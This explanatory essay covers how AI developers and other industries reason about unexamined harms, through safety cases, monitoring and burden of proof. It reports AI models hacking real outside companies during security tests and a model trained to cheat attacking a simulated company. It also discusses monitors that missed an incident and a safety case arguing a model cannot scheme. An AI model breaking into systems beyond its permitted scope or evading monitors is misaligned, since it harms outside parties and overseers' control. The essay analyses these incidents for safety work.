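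None of Anthropic's pre-release checks had indicated behaviour this serious. The company had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed evidence about whether the targets were real. When it built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. At a rate of 31 per cent, ten runs would have about a 98 per cent chance of exposing the behaviour, so Anthropic had needed a different test rather than more tests.

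Those rates do not measure the risk in ordinary use. Software designed to provoke bad behaviour ran the exercise, and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in practice. The company also designed the exercise after the incidents, when it knew what to look for.

Anthropic had a faint warning during training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early versions of exercises that teach a model to respect limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on behaviour tests, but the difference was no larger than the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake based on imperfect information. As with GPT-4o, people clearly preferred one version, and the evidence against it was too weak to stop the release.

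Anthropic has since added three scenarios based on that summer's incidents to its standard pre-release tests. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports on biased reasoning, the tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. Anthropic had not been tracking this tendency closely. When it measured its older models as well, it found that the tendency had generally declined from one model to the next, although Mythos 5 was worse than the model before it.

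### What the published cases leave out

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full account. Irregular said the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026).

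Google was among the last large developers to disclose a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, during another test that Irregular ran. The models reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

One contractor ran the tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google, so the three companies' cases are not independent evidence of how common such intrusions are. They show that several developers can overlook the same kind of problem when they rely on the same supplier, much as one mechanic's mistake can disable both of an aircraft's pumps.

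Google had known about its models' intrusions since July but disclosed them only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them in September, according to the software developer and AI blogger Willison (2026). Google said it had not thought they warranted disclosure because the models had done no harm and had stopped once they determined that the systems were real. That is a defensible reason for treating these intrusions as less serious than the others, but there would have been no public record of them if the newspaper had not asked.

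All these cases are public because somebody found something, so we can't use them to estimate how often an unexamined harm turns out to be real. A developer that searches its records and finds nothing has less reason to publish the result. If 20 developers had searched and only four had found intrusions, newspaper readers would have seen the same four stories. But even one case can show that a clean record was no evidence of safety. Before 23 July, Anthropic knew of no intrusions by its models, although the first had happened in January.

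Anthropic has published some searches that found little. After discovering the fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is evidence that Anthropic's records contain few other intrusions of that severity. Rediscovering all four known incidents was a useful check on the search, but four successes out of four are consistent with a detection probability as low as 47 per cent. The search's designers also already knew about those four incidents, which made them easier to find. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, so the result is little evidence about harms that involve no such access.

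Anthropic also searched recent tests run in its own sandboxes and found no case in which a model had broken out to reach something outside. Models had exploited several configuration mistakes, but without compromising any outside system. Anthropic has also published some evidence of how well its monitors work, from testing several of them on the first three incidents. New monitors that can stop a model while it is working caught the behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught two of the incidents. It would probably have missed the most serious one, which involved Mythos 5, where it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, so a clean report from this monitor alone would have been falsely reassuring.

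The most informative negative result came from a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight ordinary Claude models Anthropic tested attacked the simulated company. Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks, and this version attacked in 38 per cent of runs. It served as the kind of positive control Kaur recommends, because it showed that the simulation could expose a model that would attack. An ordinary model that attacked at the same rate would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of completing ten runs without an attack. The result is weaker evidence about models that would attack for reasons other than a habit of cheating, or that behave better when they detect a simulation.

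## Can an assurance case cover a harm that nobody has examined?

Anthropic's simulation produced one piece of evidence about one kind of misbehaviour. To justify releasing a product, a developer has to combine many such pieces and explain why together they show that the product is safe enough. Engineers in older industries set out that explanation in an assurance case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. By 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn as a diagram in a standard notation.

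An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false, evidence is a result or record, such as a test log, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Authors sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI framework that put evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses "no risk of novel Cyberattack". A test log cannot support that claim until someone explains why the tests would have revealed such a risk.

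### A small case for a chatbot

Suppose the chatbot company wants to release its product to adults, and its staff have listed 12 hazards. The top of its safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The chatbot is safe enough for adults to use | This follows if claims 2 and 3 are true | None of its own |
| 2. Staff have identified all significant hazards | People with suitable expertise searched systematically | The list of 12 hazards and the minutes of the meetings that produced it |
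| 3. Every hazard on the list is under control | Staff checked each one separately | Claim 4, and 11 more like it |
| 4. The chatbot gives dangerous medicine advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations about medicine | The tests resemble real questions, and the graders recognise dangerous answers | 10,000 clean tests, and the graders' results on planted dangerous answers |

Isolation is not among the 12. The company could have excellent evidence for claims 3 and 4 and still release a chatbot that isolates a fifth of its users. Claim 1 therefore depends on claim 2, for which the company has little evidence beyond meeting minutes.

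Replacing claim 2 with the more modest "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" would reward the company for a poor search. Each hazard it left off its list would be one fewer thing to prove, and with an empty list the sentence would be true of any product. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts a different objection from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. Kelly gave the sentence as an example of a case that smooths over awkward details, because it sends the reader to a log of hazards where the real arguments are much less tidy.

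### How engineers support the claim that the list is complete

Nobody can prove claim 2, because it is about what is missing from the list. Engineers can only show that they searched well, by using systematic methods such as HAZOP, studying accidents with similar products, and consulting the people who work with the system. Senior executives told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. For a chatbot, the equivalent people would include support staff and long-term users.

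Engineers also keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and what staff are doing about it. Feakins and colleagues stress that this work should start with the design and continue until the system goes out of use. Hazards that staff add after release are useful evidence about claim 2, because the original search missed them.

A company can also estimate how many hazards a search has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first team lists 20 hazards, the second lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If its 15 hazards are also 60 per cent of all the hazards, the total is 25. The two lists together contain 23, so about two are still missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

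The estimate assumes that the teams have different blind spots. If both consist of software engineers who think of a hazard as something that goes wrong in a conversation, neither will list isolation. Their lists will also overlap heavily, which makes the search look more complete than it was.

A team could even consider isolation and decide it does not belong on the list. Safety engineers count physical and environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm, so whether isolation is a "significant hazard" depends partly on who defines the term.

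### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who defended aviation's approach to software but doubted it would work for machine learning, developed the Assurance 2.0 method. It requires anyone writing an assurance case to look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would weaken or overturn a step in the argument. The aim is to keep looking until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

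A defeater can attack a claim or the argument for it. If a hospital checked 500 real conversations about medicine and found dangerous advice in five, claim 4 would almost certainly be false. If someone noticed that the testers had written all their questions in English, claim 4 might still be true, but the argument for it would fail.

The people who write an assurance case can respond to a doubt with new evidence, a change to the product or a narrower claim. Any doubt they cannot remove becomes a residual doubt. Someone then has to assess how much risk it carries, report it to the people who decide on the release, and get them to accept it.

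Now suppose a colleague writes down the doubt that nobody has studied whether months of use isolate people. The list then has 13 hazards, and claim 3 has no support for the last one. The company cannot easily accept isolation as a residual doubt, because it has no good estimate of the risk. Under Assurance 2.0 the case is incomplete, and the manager can see why. The method makes the omission visible but provides no evidence about isolation. It also works only if somebody thinks of the doubt, so a search for defeaters has a detection probability too.

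A manager might prefer a single figure for confidence in the whole case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any proposed method of calculating one would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these methods usually offer an example in which the answer looks plausible, rather than a controlled experiment. Any such figure for the chatbot's assurance case would depend heavily on a guess about claim 2.

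### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger.

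Military regulations had required safety cases since September 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the Nimrod's case, and a team from the Ministry of Defence completed it, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to the Review's executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was in both groups. When it handed over its work in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were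 still open. The ministry's team then classed H73 as "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

The 30 years of flying were weaker evidence than they seemed. Even if no such fire had happened in that time, the formula for failure-free running would give the fleet only a 75 per cent chance of getting through the next ten years without one. That calculation also assumes that nothing had changed, but the aircraft had carried permanent refuelling equipment for only about half of those years, they were ageing, and the RAF had begun to fly them much harder. In November 2004, while the ministry's team was still working on the safety case, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

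Other disasters followed long periods that looked safe. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports the Review's point that anyone who considered only past incidents could have called the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha oil platform safe the day before each disaster.

The Nimrod's list of hazards included H73, whereas the chatbot company never listed isolation. The Nimrod safety case failed because nobody assessed H73 properly. An attentive reader could at least have counted the open entries in that case, but a reader of the chatbot's case would find no open entry for isolation.

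BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in its work, in *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009. He had proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. The ministry reviewed and rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues.

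In his 2017 speech Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. Some of the dozen shortcomings he listed in military safety cases concerned the documents, which were often too long and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Others concerned who wrote and checked them. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's base knew that its safety case existed, although the crews and engineers there knew the aircraft best. Auditors of military safety cases tended to pay more attention to whether the process had been followed than to whether the argument was any good.

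### Does writing a safety case bias its authors?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more basic objection. Her papers on the subject include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her criticisms, beginning with confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. In the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* discussion (2014), Andrew Rae described Leveson's concern that regulators who read such arguments also adopt the engineers' way of thinking when they should challenge it.

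Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked in reply why the engineers who check designs in civil aviation, where certification works differently, do not suffer from the same bias "in spades". In another discussion on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor reported seeing companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems and noticing no systematic bias among the assessors.

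These replies suggest that safety cases may be no worse than the alternatives, but they do not show that either system is free of the bias. Boeing's unrealistic simulator tests for the 737 MAX are a reason to doubt that civil aviation is free of it.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias.

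A calculation shows why the bias matters to readers of a case. Suppose a skilled team could write a persuasive case for 95 per cent of safe systems and 90 per cent of unsafe ones. If the prior probability that a system is unsafe is 10 per cent, a persuasive case would lower it only to 9.5 per cent. Now suppose a hostile reviewer would find a serious flaw in 60 per cent of the persuasive cases for unsafe systems and 10 per cent of those for safe ones. If the case survives this review, the probability falls to 4.5 per cent, so most of the reduction comes from the review.

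Leveson recommends this kind of review, in which people set out to show that the system is unsafe.

### Arguing that a model cannot do harm

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged companies to produce safety cases for their most capable models and to share what they learned. Much of the early work on such cases uses an inability argument, which has two premises:

1. To cause harm Y, a model would need ability X.
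2. This model does not have ability X.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause the harm. The second premise relies on evidence of absence, so its strength depends on how likely the tests were to reveal the ability if the model had it. The first premise is about how the harm could happen, and testing the model cannot establish it. If a developer has a 5 per cent doubt about each premise, the doubt about the conclusion could be as high as 10 per cent, and perfect tests would reduce it only to 5 per cent.

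Inability arguments suit harms that require a rare skill, such as designing a weapon, but they are little use for social isolation. A chatbot only needs to be pleasant to talk to in order to take up someone's evenings, and the company sells it because it has that ability.

Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it could act covertly as well as the best humans and had at least a basic understanding of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

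### The outside review of Google DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes a test of that argument by outsiders. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Bloomfield helped devise their method, which was based on Assurance 2.0.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, so that they would not all follow the first person to speak. The team then examined the scope and the logic, and worked out its own list of ways the model might cause severe harm. Finally the reviewers weighed the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against parts of the case on which the conclusion depended. They found several gaps in its scope:

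| What Google DeepMind left unclear | Why the reviewers thought it mattered |
|---|---|
| What counts as "severe harm" | Nobody can check a claim about an undefined harm |
| Whether the claim covers mistakes, or people misusing a scheming model | The claim was broad, but the argument seemed to cover only a model with aims of its own |
| Whether "the model" includes tools, long-term memory and safeguards | These can change what a model is able to do |
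| Whether "internal deployment" means Google DeepMind or all of Google | Google has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search, Android and Gmail |
| What would show that the case no longer holds | Developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the model is supposed to lack |

The second gap is the closest to the chatbot company's problem. Google DeepMind had examined only one kind of severe harm, but a reader could take its broad claim to cover every kind. The reviewers thought that ordinary unreliability could also cause severe harm, without any scheming.

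The reviewers also disputed the first premise. Google DeepMind had reasoned that human employees under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional skill at acting covertly. It supported this with a short paragraph and no worked examples. The reviewers responded with two accidents in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

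Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike failure caused losses well above it, and one counterexample refutes a claim that something cannot happen. If Google DeepMind replies that it meant deliberate sabotage, it still needs to explain why one deliberate change could not do as much damage as one accidental change did.

The reviewers judged that the behavioural tests Google DeepMind relied on gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did poorly on the tested tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They reported these judgements in words rather than probabilities because the tests overlapped and they thought any numbers would be too subjective.

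Google DeepMind had listed some defeaters of its own and said the case would still hold in the near future. It did not estimate how much risk the defeaters carried or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers considered this a serious fault because a reader cannot accept a residual risk without knowing roughly how large it is.

The reviewers applied a demanding standard, judging Google DeepMind's case as if it had supported a decision to deploy the model, although they could not tell whether it had or was only exploratory research. They worked from published material, so Google DeepMind may have had hazard analyses they did not see. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers praised the clarity of its argument and its decision to publish the tests, and said the gaps reflected the state of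 the whole field.

One round of review took about four person-months of work. That labor costs little compared with training a leading model, but the review could delay a release unless reviewers start early.

### What assurance researchers would change

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, published a broader critique in March 2026. They argue that most AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, which the developer presents as safe "because the developer cannot find issues with the system upon deployment". They contrast this with jet engines. Engineers test an engine by firing birds at it, but the case for its safety also depends on years of earlier design decisions.

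They would have developers identify hazards first, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepts the remaining risk. In their example, a developer uses people's ratings to train a model not to help with weapons. This training can also make the model more sycophantic, so a named person would have to decide whether to accept that risk. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI before the GPT-4o update, because someone would have had to take responsibility for the risk of flattery before users complained.

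Feakins and colleagues also question how researchers decide which harms belong in a case. One influential framework covers only catastrophes that cause "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths", which excludes sycophancy and isolation unless someone can connect them with such a catastrophe. A developer can reasonably write a case about catastrophes alone, but must not then present it as a case that the product is safe.

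The worked example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also has a gap. Its top claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The paper supports this by showing how a developer could control two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. Even if both are under control, the top claim follows only if there are no other routes to catastrophe. The paper offers the example as a basic illustration, but it shows how easily even specialists can leave that assumption unstated.

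The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that developers should write safety cases. He argues that the format harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. But Greenblatt is worried about the safety cases companies will write when they want to release a product, and the Nimrod's safety case gives that worry some support.

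### OpenAI's guidelines

On 28 September 2026, two months after disclosing its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because models become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

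*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu Shuqing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines. Staff who write a safety case have to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. The case goes next to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the training run. If someone later discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause all the affected training at once.

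The dissent report assigns someone to search for defeaters, which nobody did effectively for the Nimrod safety case. That person still works for the company that wants to train the model, and may share the training team's assumptions. The guidelines could help with both problems, because they would give auditors enough access to check the case. But they were written for the dangers of training, so a team could follow them fully without considering whether the finished product isolates its users.

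OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and published an essay about it in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The new guidelines make the leaders of a training run directly responsible for its safety case,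 and count safety in their performance reviews.

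## Who has to prove what when there is no evidence?

OpenAI wrote its guidelines for itself, so OpenAI decides what happens when a safety case is weak or missing. In regulated industries, the law usually decides by placing the burden of proof on one side, which loses if it produces no evidence. The standard of proof is a separate rule that sets how much evidence that side needs.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, uses both rules to protect whistleblowers. Suppose an AI company dismisses a safety researcher who reported a danger to the state's attorney general. The researcher must first show by a "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. The company therefore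 wins if nobody has evidence on the first point, but once the researcher has proved that point, the researcher wins if nobody has evidence on the second.

Suppose nobody has studied whether the chatbot company's product isolates many of its users, and a regulator puts the chance at 10 per cent. If the regulator can block a product only by showing that harm is more likely than not, the company can go ahead. If the company has to show that the chance is below 1 per cent, it has to wait.

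The standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden of proof. If a company can meet its burden with a two-page statement, it is nearly as free as a company with no burden.

### Oil platforms after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental Petroleum. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Workers had taken a safety valve off a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. A government inspector who visited the month before had not noticed that the platform's system for passing on such information was failing. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

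Before Cullen's 1990 report, the government wrote detailed rules for oil platforms and sent inspectors to look for breaches. An operator that followed the rules could keep producing oil unless somebody found a fault. Cullen recommended requiring each operator to submit a safety case. Since late 1995, operators in British waters have needed the regulator to accept their safety case before they can run a platform.

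The operator has to show that it has reduced the risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", which means adding protection until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. British law also requires an employer on trial for breaking this duty to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

The industry spent about £1 billion on safety measures before Cullen reported, according to the trade body Oil & Gas UK. No British platform has had a comparable disaster since, but this is weaker evidence for the new rules than it sounds. If such disasters happened about once every 20 years on average under the old system, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of going 31 years without one. The Nimrod safety case also showed that people can meet this kind of burden of proof on paper while leaving the hazard in place.

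### Chemicals with and without data

The United States and the European Union took opposite positions on who must produce evidence about the safety of industrial chemicals. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, it let companies keep selling the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market, most of which had little safety data. Before the EPA could order tests on a chemical, it had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and exposed people to it. It also had to issue a formal rule, which could take years. GAO reported in 2005 that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000.

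A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it, but did not have to test it first. If the EPA did nothing, the company could go ahead. GAO found that about 85 per cent of these notices contained no health test data. Testing could only give the EPA a reason to object, so a company had little incentive to test.

The standard of proof was an obstacle to regulation even when evidence was plentiful. Nobody seriously doubted that asbestos kills people when the EPA banned most uses of it in 1989, after ten years of work. A federal appeals court still overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the EPA had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk.

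The EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, includes an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance each year has to register it with safety data, and has to supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Under an earlier European law, governments had to assess the older chemicals. They chose 141 as priorities and finished assessing only some of them. By the last REACH deadline for older chemicals, in 2018, companies had registered about 21,500 substances.

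The European Commission estimated in 2003 that this would cost chemical makers about €2.3 billion over 11 years. Much of the data was also poor. In 2018 the EU's chemicals agency found important safety information missing from about three quarters of the registrations it examined closely. It had tended to pick registrations that looked doubtful, so the overall share was probably lower. But a company could put its product on the market with an incomplete file before anyone had checked it.

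Congress rewrote the American law in 2016. The EPA now has to rule on each new chemical before it goes on sale, and can restrict a chemical for lack of information. The agency can also order tests more easily, and no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy.

| Rule | Who has to act | What happens if nobody has evidence | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1976 to 2016 | The EPA | The chemical stays on sale | Few chemicals tested |
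| EU since 2007 | The company | The company may not sell the chemical | Costs to companies, and many incomplete files |
| US since 2016, new chemicals | The EPA, which can demand data from the company | The EPA restricts the chemical or orders tests | Long delays |
| US since 2016, older chemicals | The EPA | The chemical stays on sale during the review | Slow reviews |

GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had typically met its 90-day deadline for new chemicals less than 10 per cent of the time since 2017. Some of the delayed chemicals may be safer than the ones they would replace, and in those cases the delay prolongs the harm from the older ones. The burden of proof for older chemicals remains largely on the EPA, which did not ban the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States until 2024.

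### How NASA reversed the burden

Even when a written rule requires engineers to prove that a system is safe, the people in a meeting may instead demand proof that it is unsafe. The NRC did this before it let Davis-Besse keep running, and NASA did it twice with the space shuttle.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rings and let hot gas through. They did not want to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The air was 36 degrees when Challenger took off. A seal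 failed, and all seven astronauts died.

Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry, that his side had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". He said this reversed the usual rule for a flight review. The engineers could not meet that standard, because nobody had properly tested the seals at those temperatures and damage had also occurred on a warm flight.

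The people in the discussion did have better evidence than they used. They judged the effect of temperature only from the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern. The commission added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. Engineers had inspected the seals after flights, so the undamaged flights were evidence of absence, and leaving them out hid the danger.

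About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. They tried three times to get the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but managers cancelled or declined to pursue every attempt. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers wanted the engineers to establish a firm need for the pictures, but the engineers could not show that the wing was damaged without seeing it. Columbia broke up on 1 February as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts.

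The managers were reassured by earlier flights. Foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions for which there were usable pictures, and had never destroyed a shuttle. By the rule of three, about 63 such flights without a disaster put the risk at no more than about 5 per cent a flight, which is an alarming upper limit for a crewed spacecraft. This piece of foam was also unusually large.

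Getting the pictures would have taken little effort by comparison. Some managers believed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing. NASA studied the question at the board's request. It concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible if NASA had learned of the damage early in the mission, though nobody can know whether the rescue would have worked.

### What AI law asks about risks nobody has specified

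California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must follow that framework and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

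The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. The law therefore does not cover isolation, however many people it affects. Each year a state department must recommend updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but it does not have to reconsider the list of harms.

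Even for the listed harms, SB 53 does not require a developer to convince anyone that its model is safe enough to release. Lawyers distinguish a duty to produce evidence from a duty to persuade, and SB 53 mainly imposes the first. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that this is too weak. ARI preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature had passed, which barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks.

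*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that makes companies disclose what they know can help legislators decide what to do next. But SB 53 will supply little evidence about isolation, because companies have to disclose only assessments of the catastrophes the law lists.

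The EU goes further in the European Commission's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other risks, starting from a wide list that includes risks to public mental health. They can draw on incident records and interviews with people the model may affect, and they must run some open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour.

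A developer must set criteria for what is acceptable for every systemic risk it identifies, and explain why its model meets them. It must leave a safety margin for errors such as weak tests, and state what would make its justification fail. It may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the developer has to repeat the process until it judges every identified risk acceptable.

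Under the code, a developer could still leave isolation off its list of systemic risks. A systemic risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a much simpler chatbot might also isolate people. The developer makes that judgement itself, and when it decides to proceed, it has to justify the decision only for the risks it has listed. The code requires the developer to tell the EU's AI Office how it looked for risks, so an official could ask why isolation is missing.

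A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress before Politico published it in October 2026 would have placed the burden of proof on the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The bill's thresholds for deaths and damage resembled California's. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

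According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

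| | Harms covered | Who has to produce evidence | If nobody has studied isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A fixed list of catastrophes | The developer, by publishing its assessments | The developer need not mention it |
| EU code | Four named risks and any others the developer identifies | The developer, by justifying its decision to proceed | It matters only if the developer identifies it as systemic |
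| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophes of three kinds | The government, in court, if it wants to block a model | The government cannot block the model |

One argument for making the government go to court is that officials who can block a product without evidence can also use that power to punish a company they dislike. Hashim thinks Anthropic, which had been in conflict with the government, was trying to protect itself. But "imminent" is a very high standard for a risk nobody has studied. The government would need evidence to act, and the draft would give it few ways to get any beyond the evaluators' checks. The EPA was in much the same position for 40 years.

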